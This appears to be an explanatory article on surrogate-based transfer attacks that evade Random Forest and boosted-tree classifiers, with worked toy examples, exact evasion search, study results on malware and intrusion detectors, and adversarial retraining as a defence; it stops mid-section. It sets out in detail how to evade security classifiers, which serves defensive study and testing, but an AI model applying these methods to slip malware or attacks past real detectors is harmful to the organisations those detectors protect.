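# Defending Random Forests and Other Tree Ensembles Against Surrogate-Based Evasion Attacks

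## How can an attacker fool a Random Forest through an imitation of it?

Tree ensembles, mainly Random Forests and gradient-boosted trees, are machine-learning models that combine the outputs of many decision trees. They are common for tabular data, as in malware detection, fraud detection and credit scoring, where somebody often stands to gain from a wrong answer. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. For example, an attacker can alter a malicious program until the detector labels it benign.

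The best-known evasion attacks work on neural networks. They use the network's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input value changes. A tree ensemble has no useful gradient, so an attacker can instead train a neural network to imitate the ensemble, compute the attack on the imitation, and send the result to the ensemble. The deployed ensemble is called the *target*, and the imitation is the *surrogate* (some papers call it the "substitute"). An attack computed on the surrogate and used on the target is a *transfer attack*.

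### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree classifies an input through a chain of comparisons. Each internal node compares one feature (a number describing the input) with a fixed threshold, and the result determines which branch the input takes. The leaf at the end of the path holds the prediction. During training, the usual algorithm tries many thresholds on many features at each node and keeps the split that best separates the classes among the training examples that reach that node.

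Single decision trees make many errors. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) proposed training many versions of a predictor and letting them vote. Each version learns from examples drawn at random with replacement from the training set, so some examples appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) added a second source of randomness by allowing each node to split only on a small, randomly drawn group of features. Each tree casts one vote, and the forest outputs the class with the most votes. On a letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes, the individual trees had an error rate of 19.8%, compared with 3.5% for the forest of 100 trees. The popular Python library scikit-learn instead averages the trees' class probabilities (scikit-learn, *Ensemble methods*).

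Breiman also proved that a forest's error rate on new data is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s, the strength, is the average margin by which votes for the right class exceed votes for the strongest wrong one, and ρ is the average correlation between the trees. Accurate trees that err on different inputs therefore make a good forest. But the bound assumes that inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for inputs that most of the trees misclassify.

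A gradient-boosted model sums the outputs of its trees. In XGBoost, a widely used implementation (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), each tree's output is the numerical score stored in the leaf that the input reaches. Training adds trees one at a time, choosing each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. The "gradient" in the name is the derivative of the training error with respect to the model's *output*, which the algorithm uses to choose the next tree. An attacker needs the derivative with respect to the *input*, which boosting does not supply.

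### A forest of three trees

The attack is simple enough to follow by hand on a forest with three features, x1, x2 and x3, and three trees with one split each. The first tree votes "malicious" when x1 exceeds 0.50, and the second and third trees apply the same rule to x2 and x3. The malicious input (0.55, 0.58, 0.90) gets three malicious votes.

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest |
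|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.58, 0.90) | malicious | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| (0.54, 0.57, 0.89) | malicious | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| (0.45, 0.58, 0.90) | benign | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| (0.45, 0.48, 0.90) | benign | benign | malicious | benign |

In the second row, every feature has dropped by 0.01 and no vote has changed, because a tree's output is piecewise constant; scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* describes such predictions as "neither smooth nor continuous". The three thresholds divide the input space into eight boxes, and the forest's output is constant inside each one. The gradient is zero inside a box and undefined on its boundaries, so the attacker can't use it to find the direction of the nearest boundary. A real forest has far more boxes, and a boosted model assigns a sum of scores to each one, but the output is still constant within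 each box.

The evasion in the last row succeeds because lowering x1 and x2 by 0.1 flips two of the three votes, which changes the majority.

### Access and budget

How hard it is to find that last row depends on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between, and security researchers commonly assume that the attacker knows which features the model uses and has data similar to the training set.

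With white-box access to the three-tree forest no surrogate is needed, since the attacker can simply read off the thresholds. Without it the attacker must search, and has to limit how far the input moves, because a program altered beyond recognition may no longer do its job. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, give the standard definition. For a classifier f and an input x with true label y, an adversarial example is an input x′ such that

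‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the subscript p states which norm measures the change. Three norms are standard:

- L0 counts the features that changed.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single feature.

The change of −0.1 to both x1 and x2 has an L0 size of 2, an L2 size of about 0.141 and an L∞ size of 0.1.

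This change is also larger than necessary. The three features of the original input lie 0.05, 0.08 and 0.40 above their thresholds, and the attacker must bring two of them down to 0.50 or below. Lowering x1 and x2 requires the least change, so the smallest L∞ change that evades the forest is 0.08. If the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.07, no attack on this input can succeed. In L2, the smallest successful change is about 0.094.

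Norms suit images better than tables. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". The L0 change is only 1, but the applicant's real risk has changed, so the new decision may well be right. Features on different scales are also a problem, since a change of 0.1 may be large for one column and trivial for another. Experimenters often rescale every feature to have a standard deviation of one, so that ε is measured in standard deviations.

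### Two gradient attacks

Most of the transfer attacks on forests use one of two methods, and both need a model with a loss function L(x, y), a number that grows as the model's confidence in the correct label y falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, has one entry per feature, and its sign says whether raising that feature makes an error more or less likely. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, uses only the signs:

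x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget, in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Proj( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

The projection, Proj, moves the input back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. For an L∞ budget, it clips each feature to within ε of its original value. PGD also works with L2 budgets, where each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

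Neither method changes the input when applied directly to the three-tree forest. The gradient at (0.55, 0.58, 0.90) is zero in every entry, so its sign is also zero and x′ equals x.

### The attack through a surrogate

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes an early general form of the attack, which works on many types of target. Against a tree ensemble, the attack proceeds as follows.

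1. The attacker collects inputs of the kind that the target handles.
2. The attacker submits them to the target and records its answers.
3. The attacker trains a neural network on these pairs, with the target's answers as the labels. The true labels do not matter here, because the aim is to copy the target, errors included.
4. The attacker runs FGSM or PGD on the network, whose gradients are fully available.
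5. The attacker sends the altered inputs to the target.

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) carried out this procedure against a malware detector in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*. The target was a Random Forest of 200 trees, each at most 15 levels deep, trained on Windows program files. Each file was described by 30 numbers, such as its size, byte statistics and counts of imported functions. The forest classified 88.20% of the test files correctly. The surrogate was a small neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, fitted to the forest's answers, and its test accuracy was only 73.97%. The PGD attack took ten steps of ε/4 each. The forest often misclassified the inputs produced using this surrogate, so an attacker does not need an accurate copy of the forest.

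In the second step, the attacker can choose queries that reveal the most about the target's decision boundary, rather than submit whatever data are available. Papernot and colleagues trained a rough surrogate on 100 images of handwritten digits, then used its gradients to make new inputs by shifting each existing one slightly in the direction that most affected the surrogate's output. They had the target label the new inputs, retrained the surrogate, and repeated the cycle.

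Some attackers build a surrogate without querying the target. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) trained surrogates on separate data from the same source as the target's, using the ordinary labels rather than the target's predictions. This leaves a defender with no unusual traffic to notice before the attack arrives.

On the three-tree forest the procedure can be worked through in numbers. Suppose that the attacker's network has learned a smoothed version of the three steps. Its output is

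g(x) = ⅓ [s(x1) + s(x2) + s(x3)], with s(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−40(u − 0.5))),

and it classifies an input as malicious when g exceeds 0.5. The function s climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around the threshold, so it resembles a tree's vote with the corner rounded off. At the original input g is 0.95, and its gradient is about 1.40 for x1, 0.50 for x2 and almost nothing (0.0000015) for x3. All three entries are positive, so lowering any of the features makes the input look less malicious to the network.

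FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowers all three features and gives (0.45, 0.48, 0.80), where g is 0.48 and the network classifies the input as benign. The attacker submits this input to the forest. Trees 1 and 2 vote benign and tree 3 votes malicious, so the attack succeeds. The change to x3 was unnecessary. FGSM made it because it ignores the size of the gradient and moves a feature with a tiny slope as far as any other. Undoing that change gives the evasion in the table, (0.45, 0.48, 0.90). PGD with steps of 0.025 reaches the same point as FGSM after four steps and stays there, because the signs of the gradient never change. The two attacks give different results only where the surrogate's surface bends enough to reverse a sign.

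The surrogate's boundary differs from the forest's. With ε = 0.08, FGSM produces (0.47, 0.50, 0.82), which evades the forest even though the network still classifies it as malicious, with g = 0.58. In other cases, an input that barely fools the surrogate does not fool the target. Demontis and colleagues therefore use the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confidently wrong as possible, since such examples are more likely to transfer than those that stop just past the surrogate's boundary.

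### Why the examples transfer

The usual explanation for why an attack built on an imitation also fools the forest is that models trained on similar data tend to divide the input space in similar ways. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) relies on this to attack a forest through a convolutional neural network. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites work by Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that the weakness belongs to the dataset more than to the model, which would explain transfer between architectures as different as networks and trees. Demontis and colleagues make the idea precise for targets that have gradients. Under an L2 budget of ε, the target's loss rises by roughly ε times the length of its gradient times the cosine of the angle between its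 gradient and the surrogate's. A forest has no gradient, so they inspected the trees themselves. One node in a digit classifier had a threshold of 0.002 on a pixel whose values ran from 0 to 1, and the attack crossed it by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028. Such thresholds arise when a pixel is nearly always black in one class, because training picks thresholds from values present in the data. An L2 attack shifts almost every feature a little, so it is likely to cross at least one threshold on the path through each tree.

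By the same reasoning, transfer should fail when an attack can change only a few features, since those changes rarely affect enough trees to change the forest's vote. Demontis and colleagues tested such an attack on Android malware, limiting it by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Because the features were yes-or-no, this limit let the attack alter only a few of them, and the forests held up much better.

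Researchers disagree about how reliably a single attempt transfers. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) tested examples from one surrogate network on 100 Random Forests, whose built-in randomness gives each a slightly different boundary, and concluded that an attacker who cannot risk a failure poses little threat. This is less reassuring for the owner of a malware filter, where a rejected file may have no consequences for its author, who can submit another variant a minute later.

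### Where a defender can intervene

The attack on the three-tree forest depended on several choices that the forest's owner can change. The owner can add (0.45, 0.48, 0.90) to the training data with its correct label, malicious, and refit the forest. The owner can also change the split rule, which put the thresholds at 0.50 without accounting for an attacker who can move a feature by 0.1. Finally, the owner can change the prediction rule. The forest could use a random selection of trees for each query, or take a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

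A fourth place to defend is the choice of features and the design of the ensemble. Altering two features was enough to change the forest's vote here, and a model that bases its decision on more features might require more alterations. The last is access to the forest. Because the surrogate learned from the forest's answers, the owner can restrict or monitor queries, and can also screen inputs for signs of manipulation before the forest classifies them.

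## How vulnerable is a forest after a surrogate attack has succeeded?

The forest-based malware detector that Alevcan and colleagues attacked classified 88.2% of its test files correctly before the attack and 47.1% after it. Before choosing a defence, the owner of such a forest needs to know how much of this drop the surrogate caused, and whether an attacker could produce it with real programs. In one study of network traffic, a transfer attack reduced a forest's accuracy from nearly 100% to 26.8%, but in another study such an attack had almost no effect.

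### The malware result

Alevcan and colleagues took their files from EMBER2018, a public benchmark for detecting malicious Windows programs. They used 9,693 files for training and 1,195 for testing, about half of them malicious. They measured ε in standard deviations. For five of the eight budgets, the table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked files that the forest misclassified.

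| Budget ε | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% |

FGSM beat PGD at all eight budgets, by 3 to 9 percentage points, even though PGD is usually the stronger attack on the model whose gradients it uses. The researchers attribute this to PGD overfitting the surrogate. Its repeated steps follow small bends in the network's surface that the forest does not share, while FGSM's single step keeps to a direction that works on both models.

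They also tested whether a second detector would flag the attacked files. They trained a one-class support vector machine, which learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags the rest, only on unattacked benign files. It flagged 34.1% of the unattacked test files but only 22.7% of the attacked ones. This is probably because half of the test files were malware, and an attack that makes the surrogate classify malware as benign also moves it towards the region that the second detector classifies as ordinary.

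The paper recommends, but does not test, retraining on FGSM examples, combining different kinds of detector, hardening the features, running regular automated attacks on one's own system, and adding signature-based and behaviour-based detection.

### What the success rate includes

The forest misclassified 11.8% of the test files before the attack, and the attack's success rate includes these errors. The attack therefore added only about 7 percentage points to the error rate at ε = 0.01, but 41 at ε = 0.15.

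The published figures also imply that FGSM flipped between 47% and 60% of the files that had been classified correctly. Accuracy fell by 41.1 percentage points from 88.2%, so the share is 47% if every file that was already wrong stayed wrong, and 60% if the attack happened to correct all of them. The true share is probably near the lower end, since FGSM is designed to make errors worse.

The success rate also mixes two kinds of error. It counts malware classified as benign, but also benign files classified as malicious, which few malware authors would want. The share of malware that the forest detected is a better measure of evasion. It fell from 89.3% to 47.5% under FGSM and to 56.4% under PGD, so both attacks hid malicious files from the forest.

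It is less clear that the surrogate caused the loss, because a forest can also change its answer when features move at random. For example, if an attacker with no surrogate takes the malicious input (0.55, 0.58, 0.90) and moves each feature up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the three-tree forest changes its answer whenever x1 and x2 both go down, which happens a quarter of the time. FGSM with the same budget succeeds every time, so the surrogate raises the success rate by 75 percentage points. An experimenter can measure this difference by also attacking the target with random signs and the same ε. Alevcan and colleagues ran no such control. Their forest contains many thresholds that random changes could cross, so how much of the 41-point loss came from the surrogate's gradients is unknown.

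The comparison between FGSM and PGD has a similar problem. FGSM moves every feature by the full ε, whereas PGD can move a feature by less when the sign of its gradient flips between steps. PGD's changes were on average 21% smaller in L2 norm, so FGSM may have done better partly because it changed the files more.

PGD's changes at ε = 0.10 were about as large in L2 as FGSM's at ε = 0.078. A rough interpolation between the published budgets gives FGSM a success rate of about 40% at that size, against 36.2% for PGD, so matching the attacks by size shrinks the gap from 9 points to less than 4. At PGD's largest budget, the matched gap is still nearly 8 points. The size of the changes therefore explains part of FGSM's lead, and overfitting remains a reasonable guess for the rest.

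The paper reports a statistically significant difference between the attacks (p < 0.002). Its tests treat the eight budgets as separate observations, although all eight use the same test files, forest and surrogate. The tests show that FGSM's lead was consistent across budgets, but not whether it would recur with a different forest or with a surrogate trained from a new random start.

### From feature values back to files

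Alevcan and colleagues changed the 30 numbers that describe each file but never built a program with the new numbers. Security researchers call the set of possible feature values the *feature space*, and the set of real files or real network traffic the *problem space*. A point in feature space may have no counterpart in problem space. FGSM changed the mean, median and maximum of a file's byte counts independently, although all three depend on the same bytes. It also changed yes-or-no features, such as whether the file carries a digital signature, by fractional amounts.

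Those fractional moves probably had no effect. A tree usually splits a 0-or-1 feature at 0.5. A flag that is true for half of the files has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a budget of 0.15 moves it by only 0.075, and a rarer flag moves even less. The successful evasions must have come from features with finer scales, such as file size and byte statistics.

The paper describes its success rates as an upper bound on transfer, since requiring every altered file to still run would rule out some of the changes. That is fair for these attacks, but the forest could be more vulnerable than the rates suggest, because a transfer attack can miss evasions that a direct search of the trees would find.

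In an older study that stayed closer to real files, *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017) attacked a detector of malware in Flash, a format once common for web animations. The detector used 50 features that counted parts of the file and calls to system functions, with each count capped at 10. Removing something from a malicious file could break it, so the attack could only add content, and its budget was the total number of additions.

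The surrogate was a support vector machine with a smooth decision function, trained on the same data as the forest. Before the attack, the forest detected more than 98% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 2%. After 100 additions, the forest detected 40% at a false-positive rate of 5%. The support vector machine, when attacked directly, detected none of the malware.

Maiorca and colleagues warned against concluding that forests are safer. The support vector machine may have been a poor copy of the forest, in which case a direct attack would do more damage. They also described the *inverse feature-mapping problem*, the difficulty of turning a list of feature values back into a file. Allowing only additions makes this much easier. They edited some working example files by hand, but they measured detection rates on altered feature values, as in the later malware study.

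### Exact evasion search

When a transfer attack fails, the forest may be robust, or the surrogate may be a poor approximation of it. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) distinguishes these cases with a method that finds the smallest change to an input that makes a tree ensemble misclassify it. The method can also prove that no such change exists within a given budget. It requires complete knowledge of the trees, which the owner always has.

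A forest's output is constant within each box of the input space, so the search only involves choosing which side of each threshold the altered input should fall on. This makes the search a *mixed-integer linear program*, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Standard software solves such programs.

The program has two main kinds of variable. Each distinct split has a variable that equals 1 if the altered input satisfies the split's condition (for example, "x1 is at most 0.50") and 0 otherwise. Each leaf has a variable that equals 1 if the altered input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise.

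The constraints make these variables describe a possible input.

- Splits on the same feature must agree. An input with x1 at most 0.30 also has x1 at most 0.50, so the variable for 0.30 can't exceed the variable for 0.50.
- Exactly one leaf is active in each tree, so the tree's leaf variables add up to 1.
- The active leaf must match the splits on the path to it. If p is the variable for a split, the leaf variables on its "yes" side must add up to at most p, and those on its "no" side to at most 1 − p.
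- The active leaves' values, added over all trees, must give the wrong class.

The objective to minimize is the size of the change. For each feature, the smallest change that reaches a given interval between thresholds is a move to the interval's nearest edge, so the solver can compute the objective directly from the split variables.

The three-tree forest gives a program small enough to solve by hand. Let p1, p2 and p3 equal 1 when the altered x1, x2 and x3 are at most 0.50. Each tree has a single split, so it votes benign exactly when its variable is 1, and the leaf variables add nothing new. With the malicious input's distances from the three thresholds as coefficients, the smallest L∞ change is the solution to

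minimise t, subject to
0.05·p1 ≤ t, 0.08·p2 ≤ t, 0.40·p3 ≤ t,
p1 + p2 + p3 ≥ 2,
with each p equal to 0 or 1.

A solver typically begins by letting p1, p2 and p3 take fractional values. The best fractional solution is p1 = 1, p2 = 0.83 and p3 = 0.17, with t = 0.067. No real input corresponds to this solution, but it proves that every evasion needs a change of at least 0.067. The solver then tries both whole values of p2. If p2 is 0, the other two trees must both vote benign, which requires a change of 0.40. If p2 is 1, then p1 = 1 completes the majority, and a change of 0.08 is enough. The minimum is therefore 0.08, the same as by inspection. For L2, the solver minimises the sum of the squared changes, 0.0025·p1 + 0.0064·p2 + 0.16·p3.

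The same program can also produce a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction. With a budget of 0.07, neither x2 nor x3 can reach its threshold, so p2 and p3 must be 0. The three variables then can't add up to 2, so the program has no solution.

The search can be very slow on large ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that it is hard even to decide whether *any* input, at any distance, receives a given class. They did this by translating 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true.

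The translation builds one tree for each clause, and a feature above 0.5 stands for "true". In each tree, only one path makes the clause false, and the leaf at its end is worth minus the number of clauses. All other leaves are worth 1. With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies them all scores 13. If one clause fails, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. Finding an input with a positive score is therefore the same as solving the puzzle. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

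The proof concerns the worst case, and trained forests are often easier to attack. Even so, *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) reports that finding a single adversarial example can take up to an hour, depending on model size.

Faster methods don't guarantee finding the smallest change that evades the forest. One, from Kantchelian and colleagues, repeatedly changes whichever single feature helps most until the prediction flips. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes an algorithm that starts from an input the ensemble already misclassifies, represented by the leaf it reaches in each tree. The algorithm moves this input towards the original by changing one leaf at a time, as long as the ensemble still misclassifies it. On a digit classifier with 200 boosted trees for each of ten classes, it took 0.237 seconds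 per input, compared with 375 seconds for exact search. The changes it found were on average about twice as large as the smallest possible. Such methods can show that a forest is weak but not that it is robust, because they can miss evasions that exist.

Kantchelian and colleagues compared how easily models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s can be fooled, using exact search where they could. Their forest of 80 trees had an error rate of 0.20%, but across 100 test images, it and a boosted model were the easiest to fool under all four norms tested, and tiny L1 or L2 changes were enough. The comparison slightly favors the neural network and a support vector machine, because the researchers had to use approximate attacks on them, which may have overstated the change needed.

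### A forest that barely moved

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) describes a forest that did not fail, unlike those trained on digits and malware. It separated attacks from benign traffic using network flows, each a statistical summary of the packets exchanged in one connection. The data came from a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used benchmark. Zaro also removed 384,774 flows, nearly all of them exact duplicates, and fields such as addresses, ports and timestamps that could reveal which flows were attacks.

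This left 82 features, of which the attacker could change 42. Those 42 mainly describe the size, number and timing of the packets the attacker sends, along with some totals for the whole flow. The other 40, including the server's responses and the protocol's control flags, stayed fixed. Zaro applied the budget, ε, to rescaled logarithms of the features, so it limits the factor by which each feature can change. A budget of 0.2 lets a typical feature grow by a factor of about 1.9. A budget of 0.5, which Zaro treats as a stress test, lets it grow by a factor of about 5.

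The forest had 100 trees. Zaro set the forest's alarm threshold so that about 1% of benign flows would trigger an alarm, instead of taking a majority vote. The table gives the share of attack flows that the forest still detected.

| Attack on the forest | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| FGSM through a surrogate | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| PGD through a surrogate | 100.0% | 100.0% |
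| Search using the forest's scores | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Search using the forest's thresholds | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Exact search | 99.8–99.9% | 98.8–99.3% |

The searches ran on smaller samples of flows than the transfer attacks, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little. Exact search gives a range because the solver left some flows undecided. The lower figure counts only flows with a certificate, and the upper one assumes the forest would also detect the undecided flows. Across all runs on the forest and an XGBoost model, the solver found 55 evasions and left 49 flows undecided.

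These results rule out the usual objection to a failed attack, that the attack was too weak. Examples from the surrogate, a separately trained neural network, reduced a convolutional network's detection rate to 75.8% at ε = 0.5. More importantly, exact search doesn't depend on the surrogate, and it shows that for at least 98.8% of the sampled attack flows, no change to the 42 features within the larger budget evades this forest.

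Zaro also checked whether the altered flows were internally consistent. A flow's bytes per second, for example, must equal its total bytes divided by its duration. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke at least one such rule involving a changed feature, depending on the attack and the budget. Zaro then repeated most of the attacks, repairing the flows by recalculating the dependent features after every step. Under the score-based search at ε = 0.5, the forest's detection rate was 99.7% with the repair and 99.8% without it. The inconsistencies had therefore made almost no difference for this forest, though the repaired flows might still not match any real sequence of packets.

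Other forests do much worse under direct attack. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applied CAA, an attack that can search without gradients, to forests trained on three datasets. On a dataset of web addresses, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 48.3%. Zaro's certificates therefore cover one combination of forest, data and attacker, and can't replace tests of other combinations.

### Attacks missing from the training data

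A certificate also covers only inputs close to its starting point. Zaro mainly wanted to know whether robustness to small changes predicts how well a detector recognises a completely new kind of attack. To find out, Zaro retrained the models six times, leaving out one family of attacks each time, and tested them on the missing family with the same 1% false-positive target.

The forest detected 76.2% of these flows on average, although its detection rate had stayed at or above 99.7% in every attack with a budget up to 0.2. It detected all distributed denial-of-service attacks, probably because the training data still contained ordinary denial-of-service traffic, which looks similar. It detected only 57% of password-guessing attacks and 48% of port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services.

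Zaro ran everything five times with different random samples and starting points, and the port-scan average combines two runs in which the forest detected 81–85% of the scans with three in which it detected only 23–26%. Whether it caught a new attack therefore depended heavily on chance. On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the average for missing families was 83.3%, and robustness to small changes was again above 99%. The owner of a forest thus needs separate tests for disguised versions of known attacks and for new attacks.

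### Why the results disagree

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reports the most extreme drop in accuracy, also on network flows. Its dataset, ACI-IoT-2023, has one class for benign traffic and eleven for different attacks on internet-connected devices. The forest classified 99.98% of the clean flows correctly, but its accuracy fell to 26.8% after a transferred FGSM attack with ε = 0.01. Raising ε to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly more, to 26.6%.

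Ordinary transfer can't easily explain this, because the surrogate was still 95.5% accurate on the same altered flows. (The study calls the surrogate a convolutional network, but it consists of six fully connected layers.) If changes ruin the forest but hardly affect the surrogate, the forest may be reacting to *any* small change, and the surrogate's gradients may be irrelevant. A random-sign control would show whether this is so. The study describes a test with random noise of similar size and rates the forest as unsuitable under such conditions, but its text doesn't give the forest's accuracy in that test.

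The forest's 26.8% accuracy is almost exactly what a model would get by calling every flow benign, since benign traffic made up 66,299 of the 246,283 test flows, or 26.9%. Such a model would also have a weighted F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the classes) of about 0.114, and the forest scored 0.116. The forest may therefore have labelled nearly every altered flow benign. However, the study's breakdown by category doesn't quite fit this reading, because it describes the classification of benign traffic as failing too.

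One possible cause is the features, which include an identifier for each flow, the port numbers and a timestamp. If each kind of attack ran during its own period, the trees could have told the classes apart by time, and even a tiny change to the timestamp could move a flow out of its attack's period. This is a conjecture, but it would explain both the near-perfect accuracy and the collapse. An error in how the altered flows were fed to the forest, such as a mismatch in scaling, could produce the same flat pattern. Running the attack with ε = 0 would rule out such an error if it returned the clean accuracy.

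A large enough change to the inputs can make transfer look very reliable. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used logistic regression, a simple linear model, as a surrogate for a forest that detects card fraud. The forest misclassified 94% of the altered transactions that the surrogate misclassified. But this is little evidence about subtle changes, because FGSM had moved every feature by 2.2 units, taking one from about −0.002 to −2.2. The test was also small. By the paper's figures, only about 35 fraudulent transactions had got past the surrogate.

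The table sets the four larger experiments side by side. "SD" stands for standard deviation.

| Study | What the attacker could change | Budget | Forest before | Forest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alevcan and colleagues | All 30 file features | 0.15 SD | 88.2% accuracy | 47.1% accuracy |
| *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* | All 30 flow features | 0.01 SD | 99.98% accuracy | 26.8% accuracy |
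| Zaro | 42 of 82 flow features | 0.5 SD, on a log scale | 100.0% of attacks detected | 100.0% of attacks detected |
| Maiorca and colleagues | 50 counts, additions only | 100 additions | Over 98% of malware detected | 40% of malware detected |

The size of the allowed changes can't explain the pattern. The forest that degraded most faced the smallest changes, and Zaro's forest, which held up, faced some of the largest, although changes measured on a log scale are not strictly comparable with the others. A weak attack doesn't explain Zaro's result either, because exact search confirmed it.

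A forest is probably more vulnerable when its classes are poorly separated. The malware forest misclassified 11.8% of clean files, so many other files must have been close to its decision boundary, where a small change is enough to flip the prediction. Zaro's forest made almost no errors on clean attack flows, partly because Zaro's data split let flows from one attack session appear in both the training and test sets. When the forest was trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, its lowest detection rate at budgets up to 0.2 was 98.5%, slightly worse but still high. High clean accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, though, since the forest with 99.98% clean accuracy was still vulnerable.

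The alarm threshold also affects how easily a forest can be evaded. If the three-tree forest raised an alarm at a single malicious vote, an attacker would have to flip all three trees instead of two, and the smallest successful L∞ change to the malicious input would rise from 0.08 to 0.40. False alarms would also increase, because one mistaken tree could trigger them. Zaro's forest separated clean traffic so well that a threshold with 1% false positives was probably far below a majority of the votes, so an attacker would have to flip nearly every tree. The malware forest had no room to lower its threshold, since it already flagged roughly 13% of clean benign files, judging by its published precision and recall.

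Zaro also suggests, but labels as unverified, that many of the forest's splits may use the 40 features that the attacker couldn't change. None of the four studies changed one of these conditions while keeping the others fixed, so their separate effects remain unknown. Repeating Zaro's exact search with all 82 features open to the attacker would test Zaro's explanation. For the malware forest, the most useful missing experiment would take even less work, because random signs require no surrogate or solver.

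## Does retraining on adversarial examples harden a forest?

Retraining on adversarial examples usually protects a tree ensemble against the attack that produced them, but much less reliably against other attacks or an attacker who adapts to the retrained model. Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025), in *Mal-D2GAN*, retrained a malware-detecting forest until it caught every altered sample from a surrogate-based attack. After the attacker refitted the surrogate to the retrained forest, the forest caught only 0.29% of the next batch.

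### The procedure

In adversarial retraining, the owner attacks the model before the attacker does and teaches it the right answers.

1. Train the ensemble on the labelled data.
2. Attack the training inputs, or a random share of them, within a chosen budget.
3. Give each attacked input the label of the original. A disguised malicious file is still malicious.
4. Add the attacked inputs to the training set and fit the ensemble again.
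5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 against the new ensemble, until the attack mostly fails or accuracy on clean inputs drops too far.

Many experiments stop after one round of retraining, and the three-tree forest shows what one round can achieve. Suppose that every benign training example has values of 0.40 or less on all three features, every malicious one has values of 0.60 or more, and training puts each threshold midway between the classes. The owner adds the successful evasion (0.45, 0.48, 0.90) to the training set, labelled malicious. The lowest malicious values of x1 and x2 are now 0.45 and 0.48, so refitting lowers those two thresholds from 0.50 to 0.425 and 0.44. All three trees now classify the old evasion as malicious, and the smallest L∞ change that gets the original input, (0.55, 0.58, 0.90), classified as benign rises from 0.08 to 0.14.

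The threshold on x3 hasn't moved, however, because the added example has a high x3. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can still take a different malicious input, (0.52, 0.90, 0.55), and lower x1 and x3 to get (0.42, 0.90, 0.45), which two trees classify as benign. The new thresholds also cause false alarms. The forest used to classify a benign file at (0.43, 0.45, 0.20) correctly, but two trees now classify it as malicious.

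Retraining achieves even less when benign examples surround the added adversarial example. Suppose some benign files have x1 values of 0.43 and 0.47. A deeper first tree can fit all the data by voting malicious between 0.44 and 0.46, as well as above 0.50. The old evasion, with x1 at 0.45, now fails even if the other two trees stay the same. But the attacker can stop at 0.47 instead, where the first tree still votes benign, and the smallest successful change is still 0.08.

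Bagging weakens the effect further, because a single added copy is missing from the training data of about a third of the trees. The owner therefore needs many adversarial examples, spread over the region the attacker can reach.

### Where the examples come from

Generating adversarial examples from a surrogate takes the least computation, since FGSM needs only one gradient per example. The examples also resemble those in the attack the owner fears. But many of them won't fool the forest, and those that do depend on the errors of one network. Attacks built on a network with a different random start, or on one fitted to the retrained forest, may expose other weaknesses.

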